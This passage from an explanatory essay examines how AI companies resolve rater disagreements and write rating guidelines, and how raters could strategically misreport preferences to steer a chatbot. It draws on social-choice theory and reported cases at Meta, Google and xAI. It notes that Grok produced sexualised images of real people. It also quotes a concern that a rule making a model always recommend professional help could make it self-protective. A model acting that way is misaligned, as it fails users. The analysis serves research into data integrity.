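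The disagreements that lasted were mostly about whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. Two experts could accept the same rule and still disagree about whether its conditions held. Raters applying OpenAI's rule can likewise disagree about whether an answer is only "slightly" less harmless.

The technologists said they trusted the final classifications more than their first ones. The researchers couldn't test whether this trust was justified because they had no independent set of correct answers.

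They chose written, anonymous discussion because in early trials, when three experts met in person, the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant one or the one who seemed most expert. The problem persisted on video calls. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* also mentions that bias from vocal leaders is a known concern with expert panels. Paid raters may have even more reason to give way, particularly if the other person is senior to them or their employer counts disagreements against them. Someone reading the data can't tell whether raters agreed because of this pressure or because they were persuaded.

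### When a ruling becomes a rule

A ruling on one disagreement can also settle later cases. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way of turning discussions into new guidelines. When raters disagree because they lack information and are each unsure, the researchers add context to the case. When raters are each sure and still disagree, a group discusses the disagreement and writes guidance for future raters.

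In tests on the most disputed tenth of cases, the new guidance reduced disagreement by 22.2% in ratings of how similar two words are and by 11.2% in ratings of how toxic an online comment is. Adding context to every case, whether or not raters needed it, increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%, respectively. A company that responds to every disagreement by supplying more detail could therefore make some of them worse.

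Recording the reasons for a ruling may help later raters more than recording the verdict alone. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals received feedback on difficult images. Those who also read the specialists' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only which of their own labels were wrong. The sample was very small, but the result fits the way lawyers use the reasoning in past cases to decide what else a ruling covers.

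How much a ruling affects later comparisons depends on how broadly the company writes it into the guideline. Suppose a reviewer decides that an answer referring the user to a pharmacist should win because the other answer omits the warning about blood thinners. The company could add this as a narrow example about ibuprofen. It could also write a general rule that an answer with a missing safety warning loses to a referral, and raters would then have to prefer referrals in thousands of medical comparisons. Both rules are consistent with the ruling, and either would turn the minority rater's outvoted objection into company policy.

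Many disagreements can be settled before the main labelling begins. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers had people label about 50 trial items, answered their questions and revised the guideline. Five people then labelled each item, and all five chose different labels for only about 1% of items. The researchers conclude that unclear rules weren't the main cause of the remaining disagreements. The 1% figure gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and an unclear rule could easily produce splits of three against two.

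### Whether to settle a disagreement at all

The usual argument for resolving disagreements between raters is that many come from mistakes or unclear instructions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept this argument for tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. For tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as identifying sexist language, they recommend removing as much careless error as possible and preserving the differences that remain. Other tasks fall between these extremes because a guideline can define them well but some cases are still ambiguous.

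They also give an example of raters agreeing under a bad rule. Researchers who classified television programmes by type of violence got high agreement, but their rule put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in medical ratings. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had judged whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's request more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This supports clarifying unclear cases before asking doctors to debate them.

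Unclear requests explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient doctors weren't the main cause either. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and none of the features the researchers tested explained much of it. A company that treats all such disagreements as errors, or all of them as differences in values, is therefore making an assumption.

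How a company asks the question can also determine which cases seem controversial. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of raters compare answers in 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data. The raters disagreed strongly on 13% of items. When the same people scored each answer separately, they disagreed strongly on 9.8% of the answers, but these were mostly different cases, with an overlap of about 25%. Many of the disagreements might therefore have disappeared if the researchers had asked differently.

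Some developers avoid adjudication by discarding disputed cases. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three LLM graders to compare corrections to a piece of writing and kept only unanimous verdicts. Where human raters had reached a consensus, unanimous verdicts matched it 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for two-to-one verdicts. Discarding the split verdicts therefore removed less reliable labels, but for a chatbot it would also remove many of the difficult comparisons in which the company most needs to decide what it wants.

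Another option is to keep every rater's label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trains a single model to predict each rater's labels separately, so that it still learns the minority view. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) advises against removing raters for disagreeing with others and suggests checking whether each rater is self-consistent. This check protects raters who sincerely hold minority views, but a rater who misreports for political reasons can also be consistent and pass it.

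Even if the company keeps each rater's label, someone must still choose how to weigh the raters who wanted the warning against those who didn't mind its absence, because the chatbot has to give the user with back pain some answer. With separate labels, the company can revisit that choice later. It can also look for a rater who took the same side in every dispute about taxation, which it couldn't do if it had stored only the winning answers.

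## What rules do to strategic misreporting

A rater who takes the same side in every dispute about taxation may be sincere. The way the company combines the ratings determines whether that rater could get a better result by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this for raters who have no guideline.

### Lying without a guideline

In the model, a rater privately scores answers on known features, such as how detailed an answer is or how strongly it favours a party. The rater gives each feature a positive or negative weight and adds up the weighted features. The company wants the chatbot with the highest average score across all raters.

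The researchers define lying as rating by false weights, not as flipping individual ratings, because a rater who changes one rating may only be correcting a mistake.

Their simplest example has two raters and two answers. Rater 1 cares only about directness, and Rater 2 cares only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on caution.

| | Rater 1's reported score | Rater 2's reported score | Total |
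|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both honest: answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1 pretends to dislike caution: answer A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rater 1 pretends to dislike caution: answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the company choose B. Rater 1's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. The training method in this example estimates each rater's preferences separately and adds them up. A method meant to protect the worst-off rater fails in a similar way.

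One dishonest rater can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose 49 raters each care a little about accuracy, and answer A is very accurate. The fiftieth cares only about mentions of a political party, and answer B contains one faint mention. B also has many bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the fiftieth rater claims to care enormously about bullet points, the company picks B, and the other 49 lose nearly everything they wanted while the fiftieth gains only a faint mention of the party.

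This example depends on the numbers Kleine Buening and colleagues chose. The liar claims the strongest preference their model allows, and each of the others has only 1/49 of that strength, so the liar counts for as much as everyone else combined. A company could block this lie by giving all raters' preferences the same overall strength, but a result from voting theory shows that no such adjustment can block every lie.

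### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about elections in which each voter ranks the candidates and a fixed rule picks one winner. If at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking, or the rule always picks the favourite of one particular voter, called a dictator, whatever the others want.

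With two candidates, majority rule gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, because voting for the candidate they like less can only help that candidate win.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show what strategyproof training costs. If the best possible chatbot has an average score of about 1, any strategyproof method can fall short of it by at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. That is half the possible score with two raters and 98% with 50. The proof works like this:

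1. Take any strategyproof training method and any election. Turn each candidate into an answer, and each voter into a rater who gives their favourite a score of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost 0.
2. Run the training method and declare the chatbot's chosen answer the winner. This makes the training method a voting rule. No voter can gain by lying, because no rater could.
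3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must either have a dictator or never choose more than two of the candidates.
4. If it has a dictator, suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The chatbot gives the dictator's favourite, with an average score of about 1/k. The other answer would have averaged almost 1.
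5. If the rule only ever chooses between two answers, suppose all raters agree that both are worthless. The chatbot then loses almost the whole possible score.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose 50 raters have 50 different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. A rule that picks a dictator at random would choose one rater's favourite, which is worth almost nothing to the other 49, even though the shared second choice would please everyone.

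These are worst cases, and real raters usually agree on more than this. The theorem also doesn't show how often raters could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda-like averaging in standard training, and such rules could still make lying less rewarding.

### Medians and pooled choices

Some methods avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming limits on what raters want. Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each prefers results closer to their own number. They choose 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the company takes the average, it gets 5.4, and the rater who wants 7 can raise this to 6.0 by claiming to want 10. If it takes the median, the middle number, it gets 5 whether that rater says 7 or 10. The rater could change the median only by naming a number below 5,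 which would move the result further from 7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features at once. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the chatbot that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If the company knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Because it only has estimates, a small incentive remains. A rater might exaggerate a weak like in case an error makes it look like a dislike. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons per rater would halve it.

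The method avoids the theorem because the researchers assume that the company can adjust each feature independently. Each feature then becomes a choice between more and less, which a majority can settle without rewarding lies. Real features are harder to separate, since an answer with more warnings is usually longer. The researchers also assume that raters' scores are weighted sums of known features, that each rater's comparisons cover the full range of chatbots that could result, and that raters don't coordinate their lies. The company also has to record who made each rating.

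Medians also ignore accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that gives more weight to raters who have done well so far. Under one common weighting scheme, a rater with strong views can gain weight by exaggerating. Taking the median prevents this, but the platform can then never give full weight to its most accurate rater, so some error remains however long it runs.

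Ordinary training on pooled choices may also be less open to manipulation than it looks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of features. It shows that if the training questions match the ones users ask, the resulting chatbot affects people, on average, as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. If honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly, the training becomes strategyproof, because an honest choice already counts as much as any choice can and nobody can exaggerate.

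The rater in the earlier tax example gained by misreporting because they would honestly have chosen the slanted answer only 60% of the time. Real raters are probably closer to that than to perfect consistency, judging by how often people changed their minds in the earlier repeat test.

Picking raters at random can also seriously harm a minority. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly oppose it, the chatbot will usually follow the majority. In theory, the resulting loss has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on four datasets of people's choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare in these datasets, although some people still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen among the options at random.

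### Making a rating checkable

Another approach is to pay raters for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment schemes that encourage people to give their true opinions even when nobody knows the right answer. But a rater with a political aim might give up a small bonus, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many cases.

Guidelines offer a third approach, which is to ask raters for a judgment that someone else can check. Nobody can prove that a stated preference is false, but under the earlier rule that political answers should be balanced, a reviewer can show that a rater who chose the slanted answer made a mistake. A strategic rater then has to knowingly misapply a rule instead of exaggerating a preference.

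Economists have studied similar situations since *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986), which considers people whose possible reports depend on the truth. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the example of someone with $10 in their pocket, who can claim to have $20 but can't produce it. A rater whose work the company checks is in a similar position. If the guidelines leave a case open, either choice would survive a check, but if they decide the case, only one would.

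Checks that catch only large lies can have odd effects. Strausz retells an example from Green and Laffont that can be adapted to ratings of harm. Suppose a rater wants the company to remove every answer on some topic. The company wants to remove borderline and harmful answers but keep harmless ones. Its reviewers let raters overstate the harm by one step but not by two.

| The answer is really | Ratings that would survive review |
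|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless or borderline |
| Borderline | Borderline or harmful |
| Harmful | Harmful |

If the company removes everything rated borderline or harmful, the rater will call harmless answers borderline, and the company will remove all of those too. If it removes only answers rated harmful, the rater will call the borderline ones harmful but can't call the harmless ones harmful. The company then removes exactly what it wanted to, but only because the rater lied about every borderline answer. Anyone who later used those ratings to count harmful answers would overcount them.

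Green and Laffont worked out the condition under which a company can avoid this and ask for the truth without giving up any result it could otherwise get. In this example, the condition is that a rater who can pass off a harmless answer as borderline, and a borderline one as harmful, can also pass off a harmless one as harmful. A guideline that clearly separates decided cases from open ones meets the condition, because a rater has either no room to lie or complete freedom to do so. A guideline that relies on words like "slightly" may not meet it, because reviewers are likely to accept small exaggerations and reject large ones.

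In *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) note that earlier research found partial checks of this kind "essentially useless" for designing truthful procedures. They conclude that a check has to catch even tiny lies but may need to cover only a few people. Suppose a town builds a library halfway between the two residents who live furthest apart on a long road. Either of them could pull the library closer by claiming to live further out. The town has to check only those two addresses. If one is false, it ignores that person's claim and repeats the process with everyone else.

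They extend this to voting in general. With ten possible outcomes, one of their methods checks about 23 people, however many vote, to get at least 90% of the best possible total and leave people little reason to lie. A rating company could similarly focus its checks on the ratings that most affect the result. But the method needs a reliable way to tell whether a report is true. A town can check an address, and a reviewer can often check whether a rating follows a rule, but neither can check a private preference.

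In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2018) show that a procedure can be truthful without payments if the organisers can detect or prevent every lie that would benefit the person telling it. The organisers don't need to check for other lies. If a company knew that a rater favoured the tax cut, it would only have to check that rater's choices in favour of it. Companies generally don't know their raters' politics, and a choice against one rater's interests could benefit another with the opposite politics, so they have to check choices on both sides.

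### Fifty raters and a thousand comparisons

Suppose 50 raters each judge 20 different comparisons, which gives the company 1,000 labels. One rater is willing to lie but doesn't want to get caught. The guideline settles 70% of comparisons, and reviewers reliably catch wrong ratings in those.

| | No guideline | Guideline that settles 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels this rater can safely falsify | 20 | 6 |
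| Share of all 1,000 labels | 2% | 0.6% |
| Share of labels in open cases | 2% (20 of 1,000) | 2% (6 of 300) |

The guideline reduces the number of labels the rater can safely falsify by 70%. But the rater has as large a share of the open cases as before, because the guideline limits every other rater equally. If the reward model learns how to handle open cases mainly from these 300 labels, the rater's influence there hasn't changed. Reward models generalise, so labels from decided cases may slightly reduce that influence.

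The 70% figure is higher than the shares measured in public datasets, which were roughly 40% and 50%. If the guideline settled only half of the comparisons, the rater could safely falsify ten labels. The subject of the open cases also matters. Suppose this rater cares only about taxation, five of the 20 comparisons concern it, and the guideline settles just one of those five. The rater can still lie in the other four, even though the guideline settles most of the 20 comparisons.

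Real reviewers also miss some false labels, so a rater can lie occasionally at fairly low risk, even in decided cases. If the company rechecks a random 5% of labels, a rater who falsifies one decided case has a 5% chance of being caught. A rater who falsifies all 14 has a 51% chance of being caught at least once.

Catching a wrong rating also doesn't prove that the rater lied. Suppose honest raters misapply the guideline 10% of the time. About 16% of them will get at least three of their 14 decided cases wrong, so roughly eight of the 49 honest raters will look as bad as someone who deliberately falsified three. The company can correct the labels without knowing why they were wrong. To dismiss a rater for lying, it needs better evidence, such as a long series of mistakes that all favour the same party.

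### Raters who work together

If five of the 50 raters coordinate, they control the labels in 30 open cases. Those are only 3% of all labels but 10% of the labels in open cases. If the open cases all present the same kind of choice and the five always pick the answer that most other raters reject, their labels can be enough to change which answer wins.

| How the other raters split | Coordinating raters needed to reverse the majority |
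|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 2 |
| 55 to 45 | 5 |
| 60 to 40 | 9 |

The same number of raters would have been enough without a guideline. The guideline protects the 700 decided labels, but not the other 300 unless it is combined with a further safeguard.

One such safeguard is to have two randomly chosen raters judge each comparison. The chance that both belong to a group of five is 0.8%, so in decided cases an honest partner will usually disagree with a false rating and trigger a review. In open cases, a reviewer who sees the two disagree has no reason to suspect one rater more than the other.

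Raters can also gain by coordinating when none of them could gain alone. Suppose three raters vote on whether a chatbot should be blunter and whether it should tell more jokes. The first badly wants bluntness and slightly dislikes jokes. The second badly wants jokes and slightly dislikes bluntness, and the third wants neither. If all three vote honestly, both proposals lose by two votes to one. But if the first two agree to support each other's proposal, both pass, and each gets what they care about most.

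Neither of them could have gained by lying alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness only for individual lies, so their median method, which treats each feature separately, could still reward a deal like this one.

A group can also influence how other raters understand the guideline. If five raters always read a vague word the same way, a manager may assume this is the natural reading and add it to the guideline as an example. Their reading would then bind all 50 raters.

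### Ways to mislead within the rules

A careful rater can push the chatbot in a chosen direction without clearly breaking a rule. When two rules conflict, the simplest way is to apply whichever one favours the answer the rater prefers. Suppose a guideline asks for accuracy and balance without ranking them. One answer says that most economists expect a tax cut to increase the deficit. The other presents both sides but includes a doubtful claim about growth. A supporter of the cut can cite balance to choose the second answer, then cite accuracy in the next comparison if the facts there favour the cut. Each decision is defensible, and the bias is visible only across many of them. Asking raters to record which rule they used would make the pattern easier to spot, though it would slow them down.

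Vague words also give raters room to misreport. OpenAI's 2022 rule for final evaluations, for example, depended on the words "much" and "slightly". A rater can apply both words generously to a favoured answer and strictly to its rival. Worked examples narrow the range of believable readings, but a rater can still consistently choose the reading within that range that helps the favoured answer.

Some lies are about facts instead of rules. Even when a guideline clearly states that the more accurate answer wins, the rater has to judge which answer that is. Suppose a slanted answer contains a false growth figure. A rater who favors it can accept the figure and, if anyone notices, claim to have missed the error. The claim is believable because honest raters miss errors too, as Anthropic's did when they preferred replies with links that didn't work. To catch this kind of lie, a reviewer has to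 check the fact as well as the rule.

Raters may also be able to choose which cases they decide. If the guideline lets them skip subjects they don't understand, a rater can claim ignorance whenever the rules favour a side they oppose. This keeps labels the rater dislikes out of the data without adding any false ones. Selective skipping also undermines one of Wojtowicz and colleagues' results. Their random-rater procedure is strategyproof if the designer sets each rater's weight in advance, but a rater who skips selectively partly controls their own weight.

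Raters could use escalation to try to change the rules. A rater who dislikes the balance rule could send managers every case where it produces a silly result and quietly handle the cases where it works well. Managers would see a misleading sample and might weaken the rule. Every escalated case would be real, so reviewing the cases individually would reveal nothing wrong.

### How often raters misreport

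There is very little evidence on how often paid raters misreport strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic rater could achieve, but they don't measure how many raters are strategic. Researchers have mostly measured error and inconsistency, which can look the same as strategic misreporting in the data.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common errors are. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, re-judged comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data without seeing the original choices. They judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels wrong in one check and 33 of 100 in another. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the estimate probably depends heavily on which comparisons people check and how they judge them.

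The researchers also tried to find harmful labels automatically by estimating how much each label moved the reward model away from a small set of trusted examples. Among the 100 most suspicious labels, the reviewers judged 47 wrong when the trusted examples favoured concise answers and 55 when they favoured less flattering ones. A company could use the same technique to look for political slant, but someone would have to choose which examples count as balanced, and the technique would flag raters with sincere partisan views as readily as those who misreport deliberately.

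Honest inconsistency can shift average ratings rather than cancel out. In one analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who saw only the average might have suspected a deliberate effort to skew it.

Asking raters to explain themselves may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. An honest rater might therefore defend a choice they never made, and a liar's explanation could sound just as convincing. The same research found that training reward models on unstable labels didn't visibly change the usual measures of quality. A company that relies on those measures could miss a modest amount of deliberate misreporting.

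There is reason to think political lying is less common than carelessness. A rater who works faster benefits immediately if the company pays by the task, while one who steers the chatbot gets a small and uncertain benefit. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include both low effort and dishonesty in their model of raters, which makes sense because a company will usually face both. But the pool of raters can be small. Anthropic's most prolific raters in 2022 each supplied about 4% of the data on average, so one determined to steer the chatbot could have had twice the share of a rater in the 50-rater example.

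A company could get better evidence of partisan rating by secretly including political comparisons with known answers, half favouring each side. A careless rater should make mistakes in both directions, while a partisan's mistakes would mostly favour one side. This test couldn't distinguish deliberate lies from sincere bias, although the company might want to correct both.

### A guideline that settles everything

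In principle, a company could remove every opportunity to misreport by writing a guideline that settles all comparisons, with no vague words or disputed facts, and by checking every rating. The procedure would then be strategyproof towards raters, meaning that no rater could gain by lying, but only because their preferences would be irrelevant. Any rule that ignores what people report is trivially strategyproof. Fotakis and colleagues give the example of choosing among the outcomes at random with equal probability.

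A complete guideline would put its writer in the position of the dictator in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This is an inference from the theorem, and Kleine Buening and colleagues don't draw it. It needs a small adjustment because the theorem's dictator is one of the voters, and a guideline writer usually isn't one of the raters. If only the raters count as voters, there is one possible outcome. If the writer counts as a voter too, the procedure always picks the writer's favourite, which makes the writer a dictator. The writer has no reason to lie, since writing down their real preference is enough to get it.

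The loss of (k − 1)/k measures how far the chatbot falls short of what the raters want, and whether that is a problem depends on what the ratings are for. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, as in Coyne's first model, the company is not trying to satisfy them, so a large loss may not matter. But Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the chatbot should serve. If that is their role, a guideline that overrides their preferences defeats the purpose of asking them.

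Real guidelines don't determine every label, so their writers share influence with raters, but very unequally. In the 50-rater example, the guideline determines 700 labels, and a dishonest rater can safely falsify six. Someone who changed the guideline could affect more than a hundred times as many labels as that rater, without falsifying any ratings.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own methods, which let a designer decide how much each person's preferences count. They write that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but point out that ordinary training already involves such a choice, because the company chooses the raters it hires.

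The theorem also applies when a committee writes the rules, if it chooses between three or more options and its members may rank them in any order. Unless one member always gets their way, a member will sometimes be able to gain by misrepresenting which rule they want.

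## Who writes the rules and what checks them

The researchers who built InstructGPT wrote its rating guideline themselves and answered raters' questions about hard cases. Coyne quotes them as saying that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences", and by proxy to OpenAI's. Lawyers, policy staff and outside contractors now help write such rules too.

### Researchers, lawyers and contractors

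In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the standards. The document defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its products.

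Meta's standards barred chatbots from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend". They allowed false stories about public figures if the chatbot added that the story was untrue. They also allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, and a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta described the standards as a guide to acceptable answers, not necessarily ideal or even preferable ones. A rater who had only these standards would know which answers to reject but often have to choose between two acceptable ones without guidance.

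Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children, which a spokesman called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". If they were errors, staff from several departments had approved the document without catching them, so approval by many people is weak evidence that a rule is sound.

OpenAI also involves many departments in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that dozens of people have written parts of the text. Research, product, legal and communications staff are among those who comment, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version.

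*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the lead authors. The others include Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models", so the models had some part in writing the rules for their own training.

Contractors also write rules, sometimes without the AI company's knowledge. Anthropic said this happened with the list of approved websites that Surge AI's raters used.

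It is unclear how closely the public documents match the instructions that raters receive. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that the public text "may not include every detail" but was fully consistent with the behaviour the company wanted. The public text still leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Anthropic has more specific guidelines beneath its constitution on matters such as commercial viability, legal constraints and the company's reputation. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

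Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank answers. An LLM grader, human raters, or both could be applying it. If human raters do, they might read the whole text, a short version, or separate instructions that settle cases the constitution leaves open.

The difference matters for a rater who has to decide whether an answer is "appropriately warm", as OpenAI's Project Lily contractors do. Where warmth conflicts with honesty, OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery. A rater who has that rule can use it to reject a warm but misleading answer, while a rater without it must work out a limit that OpenAI has already published.

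### How far one clause reaches

In the earlier pool of 50 raters and 1,000 comparisons, a guideline clause that settles 10% of the comparisons determines 100 labels, as many as five raters supply.

That figure understates the influence of the person who writes the clause, because the clause could fix every label on one subject, while five raters' labels would be spread across all the subjects in the pool. If the 100 comparisons are all about taxation and the company assigns work at random, each rater labels about two of them, so all 50 raters would have to take part to control all 100 labels.

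The clause also affects the reward model more than a single rater does. In the paracetamol example, the ban on medical advice turned a lead of 0.41 for one answer into a lead of 2.94 for the other. One rater in 50 who always picked the less popular answer would have reduced the first lead only to 0.36.

Mistakes in a guideline also last longer than mistakes by individual raters. Suppose raters score how harmful an answer is from 0 to 10, and there is a correct score. Without a guideline, each rater typically misses it by 2 points, in a random direction. A guideline reduces this random error to 0.5, but a badly worded sentence also makes everyone's score 0.5 too high. The typical error in the average of n scores is then

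√(b² + s²/n)

where b is the error that all raters share and s is the random error of each one.

| Raters who score the answer | Typical error without a guideline | Typical error with the flawed guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With a few raters, even a flawed guideline helps a lot. Beyond 15, the company would do better without it, because random errors mostly cancel out while the shared error stays at 0.5 however many raters it hires. A reward model learns from many raters' judgements of similar questions, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for common questions, even if only one person labels each comparison.

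This example favours raters who work without a guideline, because it assumes that they don't share any mistakes, and real raters often do. Some of OpenAI's raters preferred answers with a US suicide hotline number. Hiring more people like them wouldn't have corrected that, but a guideline could have if its writer had noticed the problem.

A clause can also affect questions that it doesn't cover. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the user, they think it might come to see itself as a system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which could change its answers on other subjects. They describe this as a risk, based on their current understanding of how training generalises. If they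 are right, counting only the comparisons that a clause settles underestimates its effect.

A rater can misreport without anyone's approval, but a guideline writer usually needs other people to approve the wording. One employee at OpenAI would have trouble slipping a partisan sentence past everyone who reviews the Model Spec. Review protects the company from a rogue employee, but it doesn't protect users if the company's leaders want the sentence there.

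### Google and xAI change their instructions

Companies can influence ratings from above without a political motive. GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, used to tell raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (December 2024) described TechCrunch's finding that GlobalLogic now told raters not to skip these prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge.

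The change affected whose judgement counted on every specialist prompt. A rater who knew nothing about heart medication could now rate an answer about it highly for being clear and well organised. If the answer recommended a dangerous dose, the rating would favour bad advice even though the rater had reported honestly and followed the guideline. Some raters apparently used internal chats to raise concerns about the change.

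Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. If that is right, the new rule mainly affected Google's measurements of Gemini. Poor measurements can still lead a company to release a worse chatbot, but the raters' notes at least allow Google to analyse these ratings separately.

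xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its raters explicitly political rules. For Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, reporters obtained internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees who had worked on the chatbot Grok. xAI calls its raters tutors. It required new tutors to read a document that told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The document had ten priorities for rating answers, including being unbiased and not moralising.

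xAI's worked examples removed much of a tutor's freedom to decide what counts as moralising. The company wanted "a hard yes" to the question of whether white people can experience racism, and it marked an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. It also treated an answer saying that a diversity quota at Disney could help create meaningful representation as a violation. A tutor who thought these answers were reasonable would still have had to mark them down.

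xAI also told tutors that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. Yet Grok was not to claim that both sides of a dispute had merit when they didn't. Applying both instructions means deciding which disputes have two reasonable sides, and for the subjects in its examples xAI had already decided.

Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's methods appeared to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. One of them thought the training process for tutors was designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. This was one person's impression, but if it is right, few of the remaining tutors would use cases the guidelines leave open to push the other way. Another worker, who had experience elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

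Musk presents Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers biased towards the left. xAI's rules are hard to compare with those of its rivals. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarising subjects. He still thought xAI was the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance.

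*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how xAI later changed its guidance on sexual material during a commercial push for more users. The company first advised people on several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. Two sources said this advice had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on Grok's image generator reported being told that it was fine to label AI-made nude images. During this period, Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and promoting a measure of how many seconds users spent talking to it.

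Around the end of 2025, Grok produced many sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The new labelling advice can't be the only cause, because xAI had also relaxed other safeguards and added its image-editing tools to the social network X. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper's detailed questions, though Musk has said publicly that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal.

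Google's contractor and xAI each changed a rule about which cases raters should skip. Such a rule affects which subjects the ratings cover and who supplies the ratings, even though it doesn't specify which answer is better. A rater could follow the new rule faithfully without ever learning why the company had changed it.

### The case for written rules

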